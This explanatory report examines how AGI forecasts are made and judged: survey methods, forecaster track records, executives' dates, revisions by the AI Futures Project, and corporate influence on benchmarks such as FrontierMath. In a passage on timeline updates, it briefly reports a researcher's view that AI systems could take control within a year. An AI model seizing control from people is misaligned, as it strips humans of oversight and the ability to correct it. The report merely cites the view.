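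Moore's law gradually turned from an observation into a plan. A chipmaker can produce a new generation of chips only if its suppliers have the right machines and materials ready, and the suppliers won't invest unless they expect orders. Moore's law gave all of them the same schedule. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any firm that didn't keep to the schedule would fall behind.

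Forecasts of AGI can work the same way by drawing investment into data centres. Investors who think AGI is near fund more computing power, developers use it to train larger models, and better models arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. That annual figure is at least 600 times the roughly $500 million that Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received over a decade.

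Forecasts are harder to judge when they can affect what they predict. Let $f$ be the publicly accepted probability that AGI arrives by a certain date, and let $g(f)$ be the real probability once everyone has reacted to $f$. A forecast is right when $g(f) = f$, and more than one value of $f$ can satisfy this. For example, a public forecast of 10% might lead investors to spend little, leaving the real chance at 10%, while a forecast of 40% might persuade them to build data centres that raise it to 40%. Both forecasts would then be right, and nobody could choose between them on evidence alone, because the choice would partly be about what to build.

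More spending brings a predicted milestone closer only if a lack of money was delaying it. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme for general advances in AI, and the AI Now Institute notes that it failed even by its own standards.

A forecast can also prompt action that makes it wrong. On the a16z podcast, Altman combined his early date for the singularity with a call for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. He said he was not highly confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. If governments imposed such limits, the singularity would come later than he expected, and critics could then hold the missed date against him.

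### The charge that companies manufacture inevitability

Critics of the companies argue that forecasts give them power by helping to bring about what they predict. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes a "manufacture of inevitability". He argues that executives repeat a speculative scenario until it seems certain. Investors then fund it, researchers move to the companies that have the money, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions. Other kinds of AI research lose staff and funding, which makes alternatives to the predicted future less likely. In his view, once people accept that AGI is coming anyway, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

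O'Sullivan can draw on the companies' own statements. In an essay of January 2026, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage that was "both turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). Eight months later he urged the laboratories to slow down. He did not contradict himself, since one can believe that AGI will certainly arrive and still want it to arrive later. But by calling for a slowdown he conceded that people control the timing, which is much of what O'Sullivan wants to show.

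O'Sullivan also points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that companies drop their talk of protecting humanity whenever it threatens profit. The employees may have had other reasons to side with Altman, including a belief that the board had acted badly. Still, the board was set up to restrain the company, and it failed when it tried to use that authority.

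The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a technology that will supposedly solve everything takes priority over any particular solution. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' harm to the climate by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance. The institute adds that this reasoning makes AI specialists authorities on fields they have never worked in. Nurses, for instance, have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and they are less likely to get one if everybody believes that AGI will soon remake medicine.

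Parts of the critique no longer hold up well. O'Sullivan argues that forecasters keep AGI five to twenty years away, which is close enough to attract investment but too distant for them to be held to account. That describes many older predictions, but Anthropic named a window less than two years ahead, so the public could soon check its forecast. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models", but it is hard to call models shallow when they can finish a day's programming on their own.

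Neither point affects the argument about who decides. O'Sullivan writes that his proposals, which include citizens' assemblies and a duty on developers to demonstrate safety before release, do not depend on whether AGI arrives. If AGI is close, the case for giving the public a say is more urgent. He is less convincing when he calls the finances a "heads-we-win, tails-you-lose arrangement" in which investors keep the profits and the public absorbs the losses. That is fair where governments subsidise data centres or guarantee their debts, but shareholders bear the losses on what the companies build with their own money.

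### What the companies' defenders can reply

A motive does not make a claim false. A drug company profits when it announces that a medicine works, and some medicines do work. Huang treated motive as a reason to dismiss a claim when he told CBS that his rivals' warnings made "no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". The same argument would apply to Nvidia, whose sales depend on continued spending. Huang was half right about what his rivals want. He said they were asking for relief from existing laws, and Amodei had indeed sought an antitrust exemption. But he also said they were not asking for more laws, whereas ABC News reports that Amodei called for government regulation and OpenAI for mandatory safety requirements.

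Defenders can also point to the companies' spending as evidence that they believe their forecasts. Economists call an action a costly signal when someone who didn't believe the message would find it too expensive to send. Anyone can predict AGI for free, but few would spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres without expecting a return. Sarma and colleagues accept that the companies have far more "skin in the game" than in earlier AI booms.

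Companies' spending on AI is hardly independent confirmation of their forecasts, because the boldest forecasts often come from the companies that invest most. A company may also invest because it could not survive if a competitor built superintelligent AI first. And the largest technology companies have few other places to put so much capital.

Even a sincere investor in AGI may not think it likely. Suppose a company believes it has a 10% chance of earning $2 trillion from AGI. The expected return is $200 billion, so spending $100 billion looks worthwhile even though the company believes the investment will probably fail. Data centres can also earn money by running ordinary AI products, so a company that builds them may not be betting on AGI at all.

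The most interesting reply is that some insiders issue warnings that could cost them money. In September 2026 Altman wrote that AI progress should be slower than it could be, that safety measures "have significant costs" and that the slower pace would be worth it. He also ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*) and giving safety and alignment work as the reason (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). A listing can raise a great deal of money and lets early investors and employees sell their shares easily.

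It is hard to say how much Altman gave up. If OpenAI could not have listed on good terms in 2026, it gave up little by delaying. A joint slowdown may also require little sacrifice, since a company loses no ground when its rivals slow down too, and the leaders could even gain if the new rules kept smaller firms out. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that when Amodei made his appeal, it was unclear how far the leading companies would go in limiting themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI did both accept one concrete concession in his plan, which was to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. In the Bayesian example, these warnings probably belong somewhere between the executive who is raising money and the software boss who stands to lose everything.

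A few days before Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build self-improving models, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Resigning is a more definite sacrifice than appealing for a slowdown, so his departure is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because the two companies employ thousands of people and a few would probably leave in protest even if the risks were small. Resignations by many researchers who had worked on different projects would be stronger evidence.

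## How outside experts arrive at a date, and how accurate forecasters have been

The usual way to check executives' forecasts is to ask many other specialists the same question. Newspapers then report the answer as a single year, such as 2047. The survey team calculates that year from the individual answers, so it may be one that no respondent named. The team's choices can move the date by decades.

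### From answers to a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. All had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. The AAAI survey asked whether current methods would lead to AGI, while this one asked for dates. Its main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The survey defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than AGI, since "every task" allows no exceptions and seems to include physical work.

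Grace and colleagues turned the answers into a date in four steps:

1. Each respondent gave three points. Some named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others stated the chance after 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, giving that person's probability for every year.
3. It averaged all the curves, year by year.
4. It read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

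In symbols, if $F_i(t)$ is respondent $i$'s probability that the milestone has arrived by year $t$, and $N$ is the number of respondents (1,714 for this question), the headline year is the $t_{50}$ that satisfies

$$\bar F(t_{50}) = 0.5, \qquad \text{where} \quad \bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

The result was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027.

The wording in step 1 strongly affects the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers and found that the median respondent put the 50% point 20 years away when the question asked for a year, but 40 years away among those who were asked for a probability instead. The survey team assigned the two forms at random, so the form must have caused most of the difference. Grace and colleagues don't know which form gives more accurate answers, so they weight them equally,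 which makes 2047 a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

The averaging in step 3 is also a choice. Suppose three researchers give these probabilities, which are invented:

| | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Researcher B | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Researcher C | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Median | 20% | 35% | 50% |

The mean reaches 50% in 2050 and the median in 2060, because A's confidence pulls up the mean but not the median. Adamczewski uses the median, mostly for convenience, and has very little confidence that it is better. Averaging the years themselves would not work. When respondents estimated when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation, a few gave numbers so large that the mean was about 784,000 years.

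### The people in the sample

Surveying people who already expect AI soon can also produce an early date. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's influential survey, run in 2012 and 2013, found a median date of 2040 for human-level AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the conference groups gave the earliest dates, as would be expected, since people who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to attend a conference about it.

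AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting people based on their publications, but only 21% of those invited to the 2016 survey responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and they may have been the ones with the strongest views. The results also depend on who is in the field. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. If more of them published at the big conferences, the survey's headline date would become earlier even if nobody changed their mind.

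Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

### Two dates from one survey

Respondents to the same survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, a milestone termed full automation of labour. Their estimate was 2116.

Respondents' dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are 69 years apart, though they should be close together. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation. The gap also appeared in 2016, when respondents put high-level machine intelligence at 2061 and full automation of labour at 2138, 77 years later.

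Grace and colleagues say they can't explain the gap, but they suggest some possible reasons. Before the occupation question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" does. Some respondents may have taken "occupation" to involve more physical work, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Only the task question asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

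Whatever the cause, the gap suggests that most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked, partly from the wording of the question. Adamczewski combines the answers to the two questions and gets a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Those combined figures hide how much the researchers disagree, since a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

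Lobbyists can correctly cite the same survey for 2047 if they want rules now, or for 2116 if they want to wait. Adamczewski found that the press has reported the 2047 date far more widely.

Changes between survey rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the wording of the questions stays the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that also produced a date of 2060. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. So researchers did become more optimistic about the pace of AI, though the 2047 date itself deserves little weight.

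### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has repeatedly surveyed the same people about AI since 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes computer scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

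The panel's definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and for the likely year if they did.

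The median expert gave 80% and a conditional date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional date of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as saying that experts think AGI more likely than not by 2050. But the 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees at all:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which falls somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people.)

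Nobody has the authority to announce that AGI has arrived, so forecasts can't be judged right or wrong unless someone is chosen to decide. Having a majority of the panel decide solves this, but forecasters must then predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045.

The institute had already misdescribed the results of a question of this type. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel in November 2025, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who was certain progress would be moderate but expected a quarter of the panel to call it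 rapid would have answered 25%. The institute corrected the description and maintained that its main findings stood.

The LEAP panel's date for AGI is later than the AI Impacts survey's date for high-level machine intelligence, even though LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. The panel also answered more than two years after the survey, when AI had made a great deal of progress. The voting rule and the different mix of people may each explain some of the gap, but the two dates don't show whether experts became more or less optimistic in between.

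The panel's repeated questions provide better evidence on that. Since the summer of 2025, 264 of its experts and superforecasters have twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Company staff, academics and chief executives

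The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Industry members of the panel did not give more aggressive forecasts than academics, as they should have if working for an AI company made people expect AGI sooner. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, the experts expected more progress.

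*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of warnings from AI companies' chief executives that superintelligence is imminent. The sharpest disagreement seems to be between a few executives and almost everyone else, including other people in their industry.

Commercial incentives could explain the gap, or executives could know more because they see unreleased models. The panel's forecasts can't show which explanation is right, and its industry category may be too broad to reveal a difference limited to the few people who work with the newest systems. Forecasting records could help, because executives should be wrong much more often than outsiders if they merely exaggerate and less often if they know more.

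### The old predictions

AI has a long history of confident forecasts that failed, which the website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years".

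The archive lists forecasts that failed and some that are still open, but none that came true, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes a poll that Donald Michie took at a London lecture series in 1972, in which most respondents correctly thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. Two years earlier, Minsky had expected it by 1978. The respondents' more cautious forecast never became famous, which is one reason AI forecasting's record looks worse than it is.

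### Test scores

Most forecasts that graders can check today concern benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025.

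Superforecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored far higher than participants expected on three tests, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, and that superforecasters' predictions were the furthest off. A likely reason is that good general forecasters assume things will change about as fast as they used to. That assumption works well for elections and wars, but it leads forecasters to underestimate a technology that is speeding up.

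The newer panel also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only fifteen problems, so this meant solving five.

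Wave 8 of the survey included a question on METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

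The same experts didn't expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was assuming in April that the horizon doubled about every four months. If it did so from 3.1 hours, the time needed to reach eight would be

$$4 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{8}{3.1}\right) \approx 5.5 \text{ months}$$

which ends in the autumn of 2026. A trend can of course break, but the experts needed it to slow down sharply and almost at once. It is also notable that superforecasters were now the faster group, so the result of the 2022 tournament may no longer be a good guide to them.

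The best record on benchmarks belongs to a less distinguished group. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers at the end of 2024 to forecast the following year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, 421 people replied. Most had some experience of AI but were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts did well:

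| Measure | At time of survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real programming faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
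| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was running, and o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, so later respondents had extra information. The forecasts were very close on two tests and too high or too low on the others. They were too high on SWE-Bench Verified, where some respondents expected scores to climb quickly to the top because scores usually do once they start to rise. They were too low on Cybench, where some respondents expected companies to hide high scores to avoid scrutiny, but the companies published them.

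### Mathematics

The largest recent forecasting error was about mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind by about 2050. In another survey in December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers put that date at 2054. LEAP's experts were closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040, but only 10% by 2027.

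According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved an important open problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also settled hundreds of others.

An event that forecasters thought 10% likely is not by itself a mistake, because one such event in ten should happen. The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A low score is good. Someone who said 10% gets

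$$(0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.81$$

and someone who said 60% gets 0.16. A fair grade is the average over many questions. The trouble with AI is that the questions are not independent. If models improve faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low at once, and twenty misses may amount to little more than one misjudgement counted twenty times. This cuts both ways, since a group that did well on all twenty may have got only one thing right.

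Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had given the mathematical breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known solutions and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many public figures make predictions that one of them was likely to be right.

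### Revenue, work and the economy

Forecasters have also underestimated how much people would pay for AI. Even the AI Digest readers, who were unusually excited about AI, expected about half the actual revenue. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but that rate passed $100 billion in July.

Wider effects have been easier to predict. Most forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has occurred. At the end of 2025, people were doing 5.7% of working tasks with AI's help, somewhat more than the 4% forecast. The clearest overestimate was of public concern. AI Digest's readers predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and 0.6% did.

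### Dates from company leaders

Executives have a poor record if one counts only whether the event happened by the stated date. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three came from company leaders. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei expected it to be writing 90% of code that year, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. (The fourth was Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, and the success was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.)

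Five predictions are a small sample, and the website picks the most attention-grabbing ones. The misses also differ. Musk's prediction was wrong, and it still hasn't come true a year later. Amodei's was early, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies by the end of 2026. Altman's is hard to grade. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, contained a very similar forecast, that coding agents would start to work more like employees in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that forecast fairly accurate. People can call the same year a hit or a miss when nobody said beforehand how many agents, doing what work, would count.

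Todd judges the executives less harshly. He thinks they were the only group that was mostly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen. Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral judge, but he publishes his own errors, and the benchmark results support his view.

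Company leaders have predicted technical progress better than one would expect if they were only promoting their products. An outsider who had taken their dates and added a year would have beaten the median expert on LEAP. Their advantage may be narrow, though, because it doesn't extend to predicting what AI will be worth in 2040. It comes from knowing more than outsiders about what their own models will do next year, even if they tend to deliver later than they predict.

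Anthropic's more ambitious forecast was that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has only just begun, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

### There and back with the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes changes to its forecasts, which makes them worth following in detail. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

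For the authors, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Many readers mistook it for the median, the date by which the authors thought AGI would probably arrive. The two can differ widely. A forecaster may give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 60% chance that AGI will arrive after 2028. Over the next few months the authors seemed to move their forecasts later, partly because readers were only then learning their medians.

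In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events, and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Such a figure stretches the calendar. Twenty months of the story, from publication to the automation of programming, take

$$\frac{20}{0.65} \approx 31 \text{ months}$$

which moves that event from the start of 2027 to late 2027, and superintelligence to mid-2029. The two authors expected further delay, because they thought computing power and staff would grow more slowly. Their misses, too, went both ways. The scenario had put the SWE-Bench score at 85% by mid-2025 and the best model managed 74.5%. OpenAI's market value also lagged behind the story, but its revenue ran slightly ahead of it. By July, with more data, they had raised the 65% to about 75%.

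They had already begun to move their dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cite newly measured models, a faster doubling of the time horizon and the strength of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying, privately as well as publicly, that the automation of AI research was closer than the project thought. Private remarks are better evidence than speeches to investors because they are less useful as advertising.

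| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to the best human researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is the harder one, so the final revision was larger than it looks in the table. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

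They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. Only three months before, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods made them "somewhat more confident" in their dates. The project predicted progress that was too fast in 2025 and too slow in 2026, so it is at least not simply biased, and few groups give readers the means to check this. But Lifland's date moved by about five years in eleven months, which shows how little even a careful model constrains the answer.

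*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several people who revised their dates after reading METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take control within a year. It also lists many sceptics. Those who revised their dates were all responding to the same report on one company, so if METR's estimate is wrong, theirs are probably wrong too.

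### From next year to 2050

Each group has done best on a different kind of question. People who follow AI closely have made the most accurate one-year forecasts of benchmark results, whether or not they have distinguished careers. Superforecasters and subject experts have been about equally accurate across a broad range of topics, but both have expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. Executives have been right about the direction of progress, but their dates have been somewhat early. Nearly everyone failed to predict AI's progress in mathematics.

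A year of results from AI Digest's forecasting survey did not show whose predictions about AGI to believe. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found the two groups about equally accurate. The group that expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

One reason is that people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, who argued that it would take several decades. Erdil could expect the same progress on tests as Lifland and still forecast a later date, if he thinks a model may pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs.

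The forecasters' apparent accuracy may also reflect the period in which they were tested. Every record described here, apart from the oldest, comes from 2022 to 2026, when AI was improving unusually fast. Anyone who habitually predicted rapid progress would have looked accurate in those years, but the same habit led Simon and Minsky to make forecasts that proved wrong. We would need to see how the same forecasters do in a slow period to tell whether they have good judgement or just tend to guess high, and they haven't yet been tested in one. Sarma and colleagues say that one of the field's main weaknesses is a lack of forecasts with known outcomes, which are needed to check anyone's calibration.

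AI systems may soon take over some of this work. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill declines on less ordinary questions, such as whether one event would happen if another occurred first. The date of superintelligence is one of these questions, because it depends on whether governments and companies decide to slow down.

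## How company money shapes research, tests and publication

Benchmark scores settle most of the AI forecasts that anyone can check today, and AI companies influence those scores. They train the models, employ many of the people qualified to test them, and in one well-known case paid for the test. Company money can affect what outsiders learn even if every researcher is honest, because it helps determine which studies get done.

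### Who can afford the research

Universities used to lead much of AI research. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About a fifth of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. Spending explains much of the change. In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

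Companies still build nearly all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87, universities built one, and the rest came from collaborations or other organisations. Epoch AI decides which models count as notable, using criteria such as record performance and citations, so the list leaves out much academic work. But it covers the models that forecasts of superintelligence are about.

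The figures for people are less lopsided. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 32% went to universities. Between 2022 and 2024, the number going into industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145. Universities are no longer losing a growing share of their graduates to industry, but those who stay still have no frontier model whose internals they can study.

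Good research doesn't always need a large budget. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) than xAI's Grok 4. It gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers selected and cleaned their data carefully. Studying a system like this can teach scientists a lot about how models work, but not what the largest training runs will produce.

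### What companies study and publish

Company researchers have tended to specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and have done less work on other kinds of AI and on its social effects. This makes commercial sense, but as a result evidence about large language models accumulates much faster than evidence about the alternatives. If an alternative looks weak, that may be because it is weak or because it has received too little funding to show what it can do.

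Yann LeCun says he ran into this problem at Meta. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports an interview he gave to the Financial Times as he left. He said that product teams had chosen what was safe and proven over his researchers' new ideas, and that staying had become "politically difficult". He was sure that many people at Meta wanted him to stop saying publicly that language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

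LeCun did not say anyone had ordered him to stop, and he had given the same opinion in public while Meta's chief AI scientist. A junior researcher with the same view might have been less willing to risk saying so publicly. His account also comes from a competitor, since he left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models.

Companies restrict what they publish much more often than they have disputes with famous employees. In 2020, developers released about as many notable models with open training code as without it. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, they withheld the code for 80 of 95 models and made it fully open for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and training time of several of their most expensive models.

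Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold technical details, since competitors would copy them. But the missing figures can mislead anyone trying to follow the field. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years because the largest developers have stopped reporting theirs, so the flat trend isn't evidence that models have stopped growing. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training from the hardware and how long it ran, and those estimates have kept rising.

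### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Ars Technica reported that the problems remained unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them, as quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch but received only shortly before the o3 announcement.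 When it disclosed the partnership, it did not explain that OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions.

The access became widely known in January 2025, after a contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and said the contract had "specifically prevented" disclosure of the funder and its access. In a longer statement, Epoch AI added that nothing in the agreement had stopped it from telling the mathematicians that *an* AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch AI only from disclosing the company's identity and access, but then Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians more than it did.

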